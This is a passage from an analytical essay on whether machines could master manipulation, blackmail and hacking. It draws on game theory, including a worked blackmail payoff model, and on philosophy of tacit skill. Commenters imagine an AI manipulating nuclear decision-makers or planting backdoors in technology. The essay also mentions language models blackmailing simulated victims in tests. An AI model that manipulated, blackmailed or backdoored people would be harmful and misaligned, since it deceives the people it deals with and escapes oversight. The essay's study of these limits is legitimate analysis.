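A commenter at Astral Codex Ten also objected that the book's argument proves too much, since anything mathematically impossible for a computer is impossible for a human too. Con artists deceive people even though they cannot calculate the future of a complex system and have no privileged access to their victims' thoughts. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that speakers get only a partial picture of how their listeners are responding, and that a misunderstanding can go unnoticed for an entire conversation.

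Another commenter gave the best reply to this objection, saying that people constantly deal with things that apparently nobody can model mathematically, "Like each other." Landgrebe and Smith similarly argue that a machine has to compute its next remark as a prediction from what came before, while a person decides what to say, guided by intentions and experience. That would explain how unpredictability could stop a machine without stopping a human manipulator.

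Someone at Astral Codex Ten answered that an aircraft wing also copes with turbulence that would be infeasible to calculate, simply by having the right shape. The commenter who had defended the human side thought this a poor comparison, since a wing has no intentions and conversation involves strategy and motives. The wing is a poor model of conversation, but it shows that coping with a complex system without a mathematical model of it isn't unique to humans.

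A trained program might cope in a similar way. Nobody has to write equations for how people respond to a request, just as nobody had to write the rules for recognising faces. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that training can produce equations that no human could have designed and that people often cannot interpret. Edmonds and Gershenson (2012) argue in *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test* that a purely designed machine will never pass Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, because doing so takes a long period of learning among people. But they say that one can always turn the results of such learning into a program. Once fixed, that program could not keep adapting, so it would be vulnerable to the kind of change that follows a newspaper warning.

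Landgrebe and Smith reply that a trained network is still a mathematical model and needs suitable examples, as any other statistical model does. They also reject reinforcement learning for conversation, because a friendly chat, unlike a game of Go, has no score.

This argument is persuasive about friendly chats, but fraud is easy to score because a program could record whether a payment arrived. Getting enough practice is harder than in a board game, because every realistic attempt at fraud needs a person to respond. Landgrebe and Smith describe a 2016 project that trained a chatbot on machine-generated remarks because human ones would have cost too much. The dispute therefore depends on whether a program can learn enough from the records and attempts available to it, which the mathematics of dialogue doesn't settle.

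Experience since 2019 has counted against the more sweeping predictions. In their paper, Landgrebe and Smith reported that GPT-2, an early language model, had answered only 4.1% of the questions in one test. By 2023, a commenter at Astral Codex Ten said that experience with ChatGPT contradicted the book's claim that machines cannot learn "to conduct real conversations using machine learning". The claim may still hold under a strict definition of "real". Impressions of a chatbot are weak evidence about deception, and experiments on persuasion are a better test.

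### How far manipulation could go

Some readers of the review expected machines to manipulate people on a much larger scale. One wrote at Astral Codex Ten that "Humans can definitely be manipulated and hacked", since politicians of ordinary intelligence have done it, and that we should assume a superhuman AI could too. This commenter imagined a system allowed to talk to someone in control of nuclear weapons, which spent fifty years nudging world events towards a war. Another thought that a system without robots would still be dangerous if it had access to people, because it could persuade them, lie to them and do business with strangers online.

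A commenter disagreed, arguing that working backwards from a desired result to the actions that would produce it is especially hard. For many problems of this type, every known method takes impossibly long once the problem is large. The commenter concluded that no AI system, however intelligent, could carry out the kind of manipulation people fear on the hardware available, even with the best possible algorithm.

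That is an argument about feasibility, not computability, and it is stronger against grand plans than against ordinary deception. Finding the best possible sequence of remarks may be infeasible, as perfect chess is, but politicians and con artists manage with remarks that are merely good enough, and they choose them with ordinary human brains. Steering world events for fifty years would be much harder. Small prediction errors would add up, and the system would have only one world to work on, so it couldn't rely on succeeding with 20 out of 1,000. One commenter at Astral Codex Ten granted that an AI might be unable to start a nuclear war by sending a president exactly the right tweet, but said it could still design technology for us that contained a backdoor.

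### Whether "emulating a human ability" is well defined

The first step of the book's argument requires a machine to emulate a human system, and Maguire and colleagues doubt that anyone can say precisely what that would involve. They define emulating a human ability as matching or exceeding it, and simulating it as imitating it with limited success. To check that a machine emulates an ability, we would need a full description of that ability. Nobody has such a description of human intelligence, and if intuition goes beyond any set of rules, nobody could write one for a machine to follow.

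They also prove that no finite number of questions could settle the matter with certainty. Suppose a sealed box gives a yes or no for any number, and an observer wants to know whether it always gives yes for even numbers and no for odd ones. She tries as many numbers as she likes, gets the right answer every time, and concludes that the box follows the rule. A second box could give the same answers for all those numbers but the wrong one for a number she never tried. She would ask the same questions and wrongly conclude that this box follows the rule too. If she avoided this mistake by rejecting every box, she would be wrong about a box that did follow the rule.

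People seldom need that kind of certainty, and Maguire and colleagues agree that a good test can justify great confidence. But their proof implies that no number of successful frauds could prove that a program has everything a human con artist has. It also implies that neither a con artist's record nor a hacker's could prove the skill non-computable.

Maguire and colleagues also point out that a sufficiently detailed recording of everything a person sees and hears, including tone of voice and facial expressions, would be a finite string of ones and zeros. The finite table that covers attacks on machines therefore also covers attacks on people by text, telephone or video. The table lists what the attacker does, so no one needs to be able to model the target. This means a human target does not make the task non-computable in the strict sense. As Rapaport objected, the argument about complex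 systems is then only a claim about what is possible in practice. In their 2019 paper, Landgrebe and Smith describe the task as impossible "given our current mathematics".

Maguire and colleagues recommend asking how well machines do particular tasks. They consider it sensible to ask whether a machine translates better than the average bilingual person, but useless to ask whether human-level translation is beyond machines, because humanity as a whole sets the standard for good translation and the question has no clear meaning. The corresponding question about social engineering is whether a program deceives as many people as an average con artist does in the same number of attempts.

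## What blackmail requires, part by part

Blackmail works only if the victim understands the threat. The blackmailer must recognise that a piece of information is damaging, judge what the victim would give to keep it hidden, and make the victim believe both the threat of exposure and the promise of silence.

Some of this may be calculation, which means applying fixed rules to known figures, as in working out the interest on a loan. Some may be estimation, which means guessing at a fact that someone could in principle check, such as the weight of a parcel. Some may be judgement, where people who agree on all the facts can still disagree, for example about whether a joke was cruel.

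### The victim's choice as a sum

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a lecture first given in 1959, models the victim's choice as a simple game. The victim can comply or resist, and the threatener can then punish or let the matter drop. Ellsberg treated both blackmail and nuclear deterrence as ways of influencing someone's choice by threats.

One of Daniel Ellsberg's examples was a bank robbery in New York. A woman handed a teller a note threatening to throw acid in his face unless he filled a bag with money. He could see a glass of colourless liquid but couldn't tell what it was, and he gave her $3,420. In *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, the mathematician Bill Casselman illustrates the teller's choice with invented numbers. If the teller resists, his loss is 0 if she does nothing and 100 if she throws the acid. If he complies, his loss is 20. If p is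 the probability that she would throw the acid, resisting has an expected loss of 100p. This is more than 20 when p is above 1/5, so he should comply if he thinks the probability is higher than that. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk.

In this example, complying ends the danger. Blackmail over a secret is different, because the blackmailer still knows the secret after the victim pays. Let H be the harm of exposure, C the price, p the probability of exposure if the victim refuses, and q the probability if the victim pays. Refusing has an expected cost of pH, and paying has an expected cost of C + qH. Paying is worthwhile only if

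C < (p − q) × H.

In words, the price must be less than the harm of exposure times the fall in its probability that payment buys.

Suppose exposure would do 100,000 of harm and the blackmailer demands 10,000. If paying cuts the chance of exposure from 0.5 to 0.3, it reduces the expected harm by 0.2 × 100,000 = 20,000, so the victim should pay. But a victim who expects further demands, and eventually one too high to meet, might believe that paying cuts the chance only to 0.45. Paying 10,000 would then reduce the expected harm by only 5,000, so refusing is better.

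Further demands also raise the cost of giving in. With the first set of figures, a second payment of 10,000 that bought no extra safety would cancel out the benefit. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of threats between agents, adds that giving in to a demand for $10,000 can cost much more than $10,000 if it encourages other people to make threats.

A pocket calculator can do these sums, but H, p and q depend on the victim's fears and beliefs, which the blackmailer has to find out.

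### Recognising a damaging secret and what it is worth

Whether information is damaging depends on whom it concerns, who already knows it, and the attitudes of the time. The legal scholar Mitchell Berman (2011), in *Blackmail*, describes a man with a religious and socially conservative upbringing who has told only a few close friends that he is gay. An acquaintance who saw him leaving a gay bar could frighten him by threatening to tell his colleagues. The same threat would not frighten a man whose colleagues had all met his husband. Berman also notes that from the late eighteenth century until well into the twentieth, the typical case of blackmail involved an accusation of homosexuality, whereas writers now usually use adultery as their example.

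No fixed list of damaging facts would therefore suit every victim. But recognising them is still mostly estimation, because there is usually a right answer about how much harm exposure would do. Someone who knew what the man had told his colleagues, and how similar people had reacted to similar news, could make a reasonable guess. Novels, newspapers and court reports contain many examples of such reactions, but they rarely record what one particular man's colleagues know about him.

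Judging what the victim would give is harder. With the first set of figures, the victim should pay up to 20,000, but H is not simply a sum of money. The teller handed over the bank's money, not his own, so the 20 in Casselman's example can't be the $3,420. The 20 might stand for humiliation or trouble with his employer.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to put such different things on one scale by asking which gambles a person would accept. Suppose the teller doesn't mind whether he complies or takes a gamble with a one-in-five chance of the acid and a four-in-five chance of no harm. If the acid counts as 100 and no harm as 0, complying must count as 20. Victims don't answer such questions for their blackmailers, and Casselman says that in real life nobody can measure everything precisely enough to compute the threshold.

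There may be no probability to measure. In the best-known example from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961), an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, as if they thought red more likely. But the same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", as if they thought black more likely, so no set of probabilities fits both choices.

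A victim who knows nothing about the blackmailer may be in the same position, with no definite p or q. The formula would then predict the victim's decision badly. But Ellsberg also argued that people who choose this way are deliberate and orderly, and that a simple rule describes what they do. A program could use that rule instead of the formula.

### Making the threat believable

Once a victim has refused, exposing the secret usually gains the blackmailer nothing. In the terms of the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the threatener has no incentive to carry out the threat either before or after the victim's choice. Exposure can also endanger the blackmailer. According to a column reprinted by InvestSMART, the judge Richard Posner argued that a victim whose secret is out has nothing to lose by going to the police, unless the secret is itself a crime.

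A victim who looked only at the payoffs might therefore conclude that the blackmailer was bluffing. Ellsberg said that threateners try to overcome this doubt by limiting their own choices, staking something they would forfeit, making it unclear what would be rational, or seeming irrational. He thought Hitler really was irrational. If all the payoffs are known, one can calculate whether a threatener with limited choices would carry out the threat, but the threatener can only estimate whether the victim will believe the threat.

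Anger can also make a threat believable, and *Credible Threats* (2025) models this formally. In the model, one player chooses whether to stay out or come in. If she comes in, a second player chooses whether to share some money with her or punish her. He prefers to share unless he is frustrated, and he is frustrated only if he expected her to stay out. If he threatens to punish her and thinks she believes him, he expects her to stay out. He then gets angry if she comes in and really does want to punish her, which makes his threat credible.

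In this model, anger follows from beliefs by a rule that a computer could apply. Using the rule to predict a particular person's behaviour would still require estimating how easily that person gets angry.

### Making the promise of silence believable

A victim may believe the threat and still refuse, because paying might not buy silence. Schelling says that people need promises whenever an agreement leaves one side with an incentive to cheat, and that convincing promises can be hard to make. This is why companies benefit from the right to be sued, since few people would lend money to a company they couldn't sue for failing to repay it. A blackmailer can't offer this kind of assurance, because no court will enforce a promise of silence bought with blackmail money.

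Schelling describes a similar problem in kidnapping. A kidnapper might be willing to release a prisoner who promised not to inform on him, and the prisoner would gladly promise, but neither can find a way to make the promise binding.

Making the threat more believable can make the promise of silence less believable. Someone who seems reckless enough to reveal a secret for no gain may also seem reckless enough to reveal it after the victim has paid. Suppose this impression raises the victim's estimate of the chance of exposure from 0.5 to 0.7 if they refuse, and from 0.3 to 0.6 if they pay. The victim is now more frightened, but paying reduces their expected loss by only 10,000 instead of 20,000, which is no more than the payment itself. The blackmailer therefore has to estimate how the same behaviour will affect what the victim expects to happen after refusing and after paying.

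### A known policy of refusal

Blackmailers have little financial reason to threaten people who are known never to pay. Suppose a blackmailer demands 10,000 and counts the risk of prison as a loss of 2,000. The threat is worth making only if the chance of payment is above one in five. A blackmailer who knows the victim will refuse expects to lose 2,000, though that wouldn't stop someone acting out of spite.

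An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates. Schelling thought the law made sense, despite its apparent cruelty to the pirates' victims, because pirates have less to gain from threatening people who dare not pay. He also stressed that victims must show their obstinacy before they are threatened, because once the threatener is committed, refusing leads to the harm both sides wanted to avoid.

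A policy of refusal can be expensive when a threat comes. With the first set of figures, the expected cost is 50,000 for refusing and 40,000 for paying, including the price. If a company regularly received such threats, always refusing would save it money only if doing so reduced the number of threats by more than a fifth. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* explains why a single target facing many possible threateners, such as a government dealing with hijackers, has reason to resist even when the losses are great. A private person with one secret has less to gain from a policy of refusal, since few potential blackmailers would ever hear of it.

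Someone who refuses all blackmail but still wants to do business must also tell blackmail apart from trade. *Extortion and trade negotiations* proposes a test based on the order of the payoffs. A threat counts as blackmail only if, among other conditions, giving in leaves the victim worse off than if the threatener had done nothing, and carrying out the threat leaves the threatener worse off than not carrying it out. A program that knew all the payoffs could easily check this.

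The difficulty is knowing what would have happened without the offer, which *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* calls the default. Imagine that a photographer offers an actor some embarrassing pictures for the price a magazine would pay. If the photographer would otherwise have sold them to the magazine, the actor has gained an option, but if the photographer would otherwise have deleted them, the offer is a threat, even though its wording could be the same.

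### Why two lawful acts can make a crime

It is generally lawful to ask a married man for $10,000 or to tell his wife that he is having an affair, but it is a crime to demand $10,000 for not telling her. Berman calls this puzzling because a threat is ordinarily permissible if the threatened act is. Wendy Gordon, in *Truth and Consequences* (1993), denies that it is strictly a paradox, and other lawful acts also become criminal in combination, such as drinking and driving. *Coercion, Threats, and the Puzzle of Blackmail* (1996) traces the puzzle to the law's rarely considering people's motives. Berman's solution, the evidentiary theory, relies on motives. An acquaintance might tell the wife because she deserves to know, but one who offers to keep quiet for money gives evidence of having no such reason. Blackmail is therefore defined partly by intention, and people who agree on what someone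 said may still disagree about whether it was blackmail. Deciding whether it was takes judgement in the strong sense, but a blackmailer can get paid without deciding, and so could a program.

### Reading another person's fears

The RAND Corporation, the research institute that published Ellsberg's lecture, concluded in its summary that successful blackmail is outside the scope of logic and is "an art", because the estimates of payoffs and risks are subjective. This fits the view that reading people is a separate human faculty. People can often tell from a pause or a change of tone that someone is afraid, without being able to explain how. They can also imagine the shame of exposure because they have felt ashamed themselves.

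Schelling's observations might also seem to support this view. He had heard that patients in mental hospitals often develop attitudes, deliberately or by instinct, that make them harder to threaten and better at pressuring others. He noticed something similar in his own small children. Presumably neither the patients nor the children had calculated the likely consequences of resisting.

Something subjective can still leave plenty of evidence. A person's favourite colour is subjective, for example, but you may be able to guess it from their wardrobe. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* explains that an observer could infer a person's degrees of belief from their bets, even about events with no statistics, provided the bets were orderly enough. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, a paper on nuclear strategy, Ellsberg (1960) similarly called the payoffs and probabilities subjective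 but said they clearly depend on estimates of objective outcomes. He did not think his framework could supply the answers, and described it as at most "a machine for asking useful questions".

The case for estimation seems stronger to me than the case for a separate faculty, because nobody perceives another person's beliefs directly.

A human blackmailer can judge a victim only from what the victim says and does, what other people say about the victim, and a general knowledge of human behaviour. Having felt shame may help the blackmailer interpret this evidence, but the result is still an estimate that can be wrong. Knowing the victim's mind without any evidence would require telepathy. Making good estimates without knowing how doesn't prove that someone has a separate faculty, since people also recognise faces without knowing how they do it.

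The estimates often don't have to be precise. In the worked example, paying is worthwhile whenever it cuts the chance of exposure by more than 0.1. Predicting the victim's decision therefore doesn't require knowing whether the victim expects a cut of 0.2 or 0.3. But if the expected cut is close to 0.1, a small error could make the prediction wrong.

A program might still have trouble learning to make these estimates, because good examples are scarce. Both sides have reason to keep successful blackmail quiet, so public records probably overrepresent failures. Simulated victims, like those that language models have blackmailed in tests, could provide more examples, but they don't have real fears that a program could misread.

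## Skill that its owner cannot put into words

An experienced intruder may look over an unfamiliar program and sense which part is likely to have a flaw. A con artist on the telephone may hear doubt in a voice and change the subject before the listener objects. If asked how they knew, both might say it was just obvious. Several philosophers have argued that most expertise is like this, and that experts do not work by following rules. The claim that no algorithm could do what the expert does needs a further argument.

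### Applying a rule is itself a skill

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued against the idea that acting intelligently means first considering some truth or rule and then acting on it. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but may still play badly, because the right maxim doesn't occur to him at the right moment or because he can't see how to apply it.

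Another rule about when to apply the others wouldn't help someone who misapplies rules, since he could misapply that one too. Ryle made the same point about logic with an example borrowed from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but cannot see that the conclusion follows. The teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this as a further premise and still cannot see that the conclusion follows. The teacher could go on adding such premises forever, because accepting a premise is different from drawing a conclusion, which the pupil has to do himself.

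A con artist's apprentice would have the same trouble with a list of the signs of doubt. If the list includes a pause before answering, the apprentice still has to tell whether a particular pause shows doubt, since people also pause because they are looking for their glasses or because the line is poor. The apprentice would also have to know how to apply a second list for sorting pauses. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, notes that written assembly instructions are useful only to someone who already knows what a screw is and how to use a screwdriver.

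Ryle concluded that experts cannot tell us what they know and can only show it. But he thought we can always explain, in principle, why a skilled person tends to succeed. He also thought people can extract rules from good practice afterwards, mainly to help beginners: "Rules, like birds, must live before they can be stuffed." One of his examples of know-how was persuading juries, which is fairly close to a con artist's work.

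Computers follow rules without falling into this regress. A program is a list of instructions, but the processor needs no further instructions on how to add two numbers, because its circuits do the addition. Ryle's argument shows that rule-following has to end in something that acts without consulting a rule, but not that this has to be a person.

Some of Ryle's defenders would say that this misses his point. Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, argues that unconscious rules in an expert's head would not explain skill either, since we would still have to ask why the expert applies them correctly. If the answer is a mechanism, she doubts that we are still talking about thinking. She may be right, but like Block's objection to the machine that looks up its replies, her argument concerns whether a machine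 con artist thinks, and the victim loses the money whether or not it does.

### Whether know-how is knowledge of facts

In 2001 the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued, against Ryle, that know-how is a kind of knowledge of facts. On their account, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows that some particular way of riding is a way for her to ride, and she thinks of it in a practical manner. In *Know How* (2011), Stanley says that people who learn to swim learn the answer to the question "How could you swim?"

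They avoid the regress by denying that people must contemplate a fact before using it. The philosopher Carl Ginet had pointed out that someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door automatically. The person uses the knowledge that this opens the door without putting it into words, even silently.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out the most obvious objection to the view that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact. A swimming instructor points to someone in the pool and truthfully tells a beginner that this is a way the beginner could swim. The beginner now knows a fact that answers the question of how to swim, but still can't swim. Stanley and Williamson can reply that the beginner doesn't yet think of the fact in a practical way, but critics find this notion obscure, and Glick (2015) argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that it cannot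 solve the problem. Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify it by comparing it with a computer program, which breaks a task into steps small enough for the system to carry out. On her proposal, someone thinks of swimming practically when they represent it through instructions they can carry out.

Evidence from brain injury also seems to separate skills from facts. After an operation in 1953, Henry Molaison could form hardly any lasting memories of new facts or events. Yet over several days he got better at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, though he did not remember having tried it before. He had gained a skill without learning any fact about it that he could report. Stanley and Williamson could answer that he had gained practical knowledge that he couldn't express.

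Stanley and Williamson's later theory, set out in *Skill* (2017), fits the con artist rather well. It defines a skill as a disposition to form the knowledge an action requires in the situation at hand. A trained detective, they say, knows whether the suspect is lying. Similarly, a skilled con artist would know that this listener is beginning to doubt, and a skilled intruder would know that the flaw is probably in this part of the code. No manual could contain such facts, because they concern one listener at one moment or one piece of code. Stanley and Williamson accept that much of this knowledge cannot be explained in general terms.

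So neither side thinks that a list of sentences is enough to make someone skilled. They disagree about whether skill is knowledge of facts, but the answer makes little difference to what machines can do. Even if it is, perhaps nobody can write down the facts a con artist knows. If it isn't, a program might still have the skill.

### From Polanyi's bicycle to the expert's intuition

Polanyi's slogan, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). In an earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he illustrated the idea with cycling. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the resulting curve brings the bicycle upright. Physics gives a rule for the curve. If the bicycle leans at an angle θ and travels at speed v, the radius that keeps it in balance is roughly

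r = v² / (g × tan θ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. With a lean of 5 degrees at 5 metres per second, the radius is about 29 metres. At half that speed it is about 7 metres, so the cyclist has to steer into a curve four times as tight.

Hardly any cyclists could state this rule, and learning it would not keep a beginner from falling off. People often conflate two facts under the name "tacit knowledge": skilled people can't describe what they do, and even a correct description doesn't give others the skill. Engineers have still built robots that ride bicycles, because a robot's computer can calculate a steering correction many times a second.

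Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, offered an account of how people come to have such skills. In *Mind over Machine* (1986) they described five stages, using learning to drive as one of their examples:

1. A novice follows rules about features that anyone can recognise, such as changing gear at a certain speed.
2. An advanced beginner also uses features that are hard to define and come from experience, such as the sound of a straining engine.
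3. A competent performer faces too many features to consider, so chooses a plan that decides which of them matter, and feels responsible for how it turns out.
4. A proficient performer sees immediately what matters, but still has to work out what to do.
5. An expert sees what to do as well.

An expert intruder would go straight to the suspicious part of the program, where a novice would work through a checklist. An expert con artist would hear the target's doubt and respond without deliberating, instead of keeping to a script as a novice would. To learn whether real intruders develop this way, interviews with hackers are a better guide than driving lessons.

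The Dreyfuses also reported an informal test in which the chess master Julio Kaplan added numbers read to him at about one a second while playing a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move. He more than held his own over a series of games, although the sums took up nearly all his conscious attention. The test involved only one player, but it is reasonable evidence that a master can choose good moves without consciously reasoning about them. It cannot show whether his brain was carrying out an algorithm, because he would have been just as unaware of the algorithm.

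The objection to rules most associated with Hubert Dreyfus is that experts cope with new situations, as when a surgeon adjusts to a complication that no textbook describes. Stanley and Williamson reply that skill, which they define as a disposition, produces different knowledge in different situations and so should cope with novelty. A defender of machines can make a similar reply, because a fixed program can respond differently to different inputs, including new ones, though whether it responds well has to be tested.

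### Unstated, bodily and communal knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) that people leave knowledge unstated for three quite different reasons.

Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but people keep it secret, don't realise that others lack it, or have never had reason to spell it out. Collins had studied Western laboratories that for about twenty years could not reproduce a Moscow team's measurements on sapphire crystals. They succeeded only after scientists from both sides had worked together. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like a cyclist's balance. Collins thought this kind depended on the limits of human bodies and brains. If bicycles fell over slowly enough, people could keep them up by following a formula for balancing. Science could describe such knowledge, and engineers could build machines that have it.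 Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and individuals keep it up to date by living there. Riding through traffic is an example, because it depends on what drivers and cyclists in a given city expect of one another. Collins said that nobody knows how to make this kind explicit or build a machine that acquires it.

In intrusion, most of the unstated knowledge would be relational. A company's network has quirks that only its staff know about, and groups of hackers keep some of their methods secret. An intruder's sense of where a flaw lies probably comes from having seen many similar mistakes. The intruder might not be able to list them, but a patient researcher could recover many by comparing the programs that aroused suspicion with those that did not. Bodily skill hardly matters beyond typing. Intruders use some collective knowledge when they rely on knowing programmers' habits,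 such as which checks they find tedious, though programmers also write a great deal about their habits.

Social engineering depends more on the other two kinds. Keeping one's voice steady is somatic, and hearing doubt is partly somatic, since the ear and brain pick out a small change in tone. But deciding what the change means is collective. A long silence may be rude in one country and polite in another, and bank customers who have recently heard a lot about fraud may sound wary whoever calls them.

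The parts of blackmail draw on different mixtures of collective, relational and somatic tacit knowledge. Recognising that a secret is damaging takes mainly collective knowledge, because it depends on what a community currently finds shameful. Knowing what a particular victim would give to keep it hidden is partly relational, since the victim could tell the blackmailer but has good reason not to. Making the threat and the promise of silence believable requires a sense of how such words sound to people like the victim. That knowledge is collective, and also somatic if the blackmailer speaks instead of writing.

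On Collins's view, intrusion should be the easiest of these tasks to automate, while deceiving and threatening people should remain difficult. Polanyi's slogan alone would not predict this difference, because it applies equally to an intruder's hunches and a con artist's sense of what to say.

### From "cannot be stated" to "cannot be computed"

A set of exact rules for a task is an algorithm, so if no algorithm captures a skill, nobody can state exact rules for it. But people's inability to state such rules does not show that no algorithm captures the skill.

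Whether a person can state a skill depends on that person's insight and vocabulary, and it can change. In the 1980s, engineers at the Japanese company Matsushita could not get the bread machine they were developing to knead dough well. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer on the team, became an apprentice to a hotel's head baker and noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. After a year of trials, the team had a prototype that reproduced the movement. Non-computability, by contrast, would be a permanent fact about every possible algorithm, including those that nobody has thought of, so an expert's failure to explain a method is not evidence that the method is non-computable.

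Tanaka found the missing rule by watching, but machine learning often makes that step unnecessary. Suppose a woman can hear whether a speaker is doubtful but cannot say how she does it. She labels four recorded answers as doubtful or not. A program receives only her labels and two measurements for each answer, the pause before it and the rise in the speaker's pitch.

| Recording | Pause (seconds) | Rise in pitch (semitones) | Her label |
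|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | doubtful |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | sure |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | doubtful |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | sure |

The program gives each recording a score,

a × pause + b × rise + c,

and calls the answer doubtful if the score is above 0. The numbers a, b and c all start at 0. When the program misses a doubtful answer, it adds that recording's pause to a, its rise to b, and 1 to c. When it calls a sure answer doubtful, it subtracts them instead. This is a version of the perceptron, a method that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised in the 1950s.

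Recording 1 scores 0, which is wrong, so the program changes a, b and c to 2, 3 and 1. Recording 2 then scores 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, which is also wrong, so the numbers become 1, 2 and 0. Recording 3 scores 5, which is correct. Recording 4 scores 4, which is wrong, so the numbers become 1, 0 and −1. On a second pass, the four recordings score 1, 0, 2 and −1. The program's answers now match every label, so the numbers stop changing.

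The program now labels an answer doubtful whenever the pause is longer than one second. The woman never stated this rule, and no programmer wrote it. Face-recognition programs learn in broadly the same way, with millions of numbers instead of three. The result is still a finite list of numbers with exact instructions for using them, which makes it an algorithm.

The program in this example ignores pitch because it could match the labels on the four recordings without it. If the woman would call an answer doubtful after a one-second pause and a rise of three semitones, the program would disagree with her. More recordings might correct this, but the program's rule only has to fit her labels and may differ from the rule her brain uses.

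### Polanyi's paradox and the forecasts that failed

Economists once used Polanyi's idea to predict which jobs computers would take over. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane distinguished routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, from non-routine ones, which people do without being able to state the rules. They expected computers to replace workers only in routine tasks, at least with the technology of the time. In 2014 Autor wrote that many familiar tasks are hard to automate because "we don't know the rules", and he called this difficulty "Polanyi's paradox".

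The economist Daniel Susskind (2017), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics*, lists forecasts of this kind that soon went wrong. The 2003 paper said that computers could not readily drive a car through city traffic, and a type of driverless car appeared two years later. In 2013 Autor and a colleague wrote that taking orders and waiting tables were hard to automate. Later that year, two American restaurant chains announced that they were installing 100,000 tablets on which customers could order and pay. In 2015 Autor gave identifying a bird from a fleeting glimpse as an example of a task that is hard to automate, and a bird identification app came out that same year.

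The list is good evidence that people's inability to explain a skill is a poor guide to what machines will be unable to do. It is weaker evidence about how soon machines will manage the whole task. As Susskind acknowledges, the early driverless cars had only a low level of autonomy. The tablets let customers do part of the waiter's job, and the bird app worked from still photographs. Susskind also picked forecasts that had failed, so the list doesn't show how many similar forecasts had held up so far.

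Autor's explanation for the progress was that machines had begun to infer people's tacit rules from examples. Susskind thinks this explains only part of it, because machines often follow rules unlike ours. Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions a second, which no grandmaster does. Google's early driverless car compared what its sensors detected with a detailed map that people had prepared, and Autor likened it to a train on invisible tracks. In Susskind's view, people's inability to explain a skill limits machines only when the machines have to do the task the way people do.

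One of his examples is a program that judged from photographs whether a patch of skin was cancerous, as accurately as dermatologists did. It was a neural network that had learned from 129,450 images, much as the small program learned from four recordings. He describes it as searching those past cases for similar ones, but it didn't have to look through them for each new patient. The example fits his argument either way, since no dermatologist had to explain how to recognise a cancer.

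A machine could also deceive people without working the way a human does. If it sends written messages, it doesn't need to detect doubt in a voice. It may lose some victims whom a good con artist would have kept, but make up for them by approaching many more people.

### Relevance and changing norms

Defenders of human skill still have two good arguments, and both are about what machines can do in practice.

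Dreyfus argued that in most of life, unlike in chess, where everything that matters is on the board or in the rules, nobody can list in advance everything that might matter. His example in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) was betting on a horse race. A bettor can study the horses' ages and past results, but the outcome may depend on an allergy to a plant near the track or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. A program that checked every fact it had for relevance would never finish, and rules for choosing which facts to check would need further rules for applying them, as in Ryle's regress. Dreyfus thought people avoid the problem because their bodies, needs and upbringing make some things stand out to them from the start.

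Part of this argument doesn't apply to trained networks, since they don't work through a list of facts with a rule for each. Dreyfus accepted this in the 1992 edition of his book. He still doubted that a network would generalise as people do, because any set of examples fits more than one rule. The program that ignored pitch is a small example of this problem. He thought a machine would pick out the same similarities as people only if it had something like a human body and human needs.

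He would therefore expect a machine to deceive people well in situations like those it had learned from, but to fail suddenly when something unusual became important. Suppose a woman on the phone with someone posing as a bank official mentions that she is at her brother's funeral. A human con artist would know at once that this changed almost everything about the call. A machine of the kind Dreyfus had in mind might offer condolences and go straight back to asking for her account number. But some programs now learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which includes many descriptions of funerals, so a fair test would need situations that are rare in writing too. If machines handled those about as well as skilled people do, his objection would mostly fail as a claim about deception.

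Collins argues that what people find shameful, suspicious or polite changes as they talk to one another, and that no rule determines the next change. In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), he argued that a computer would need to be fully embedded in human society to become fluent in a language and pass a demanding version of Turing's test. A machine trained once would have the norms of its training data. He would expect it to become a worse blackmailer as attitudes changed, because it would threaten people with secrets that no longer embarrassed them and overlook others that had begun to. It should also do badly in small or private communities that leave little writing behind.

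Researchers could measure both effects by comparing a machine's judgements about recent norms with its judgements about older ones, and its success in a close-knit village with its success among people who put much of their lives online. Frequent retraining, or access to current news and conversation, should narrow the gap between recent and older norms. How much it narrows depends on what counts as taking part in a community, and Collins himself holds that people can gain considerable expertise through talk alone. Human con artists also have to catch up when they move to a new country or leave prison after twenty years.

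Both arguments are compatible with machines deceiving people. A fraud that uses one familiar story needs little sense of relevance, and the norms it relies on, such as trust in a bank's name, may last for decades. The arguments give stronger reason to doubt that a machine could keep up a long deception of one particular person, or carry out blackmail that depends on knowing what would shame that person this year.

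## How people learn to break in and to deceive

The philosophers who argued about skill took most of their examples from chess, driving and cycling. A few researchers have studied intruders and con artists directly, though *LLMs as Hackers* (2023) notes that there is little empirical research on how penetration testers work. Companies pay these testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses.

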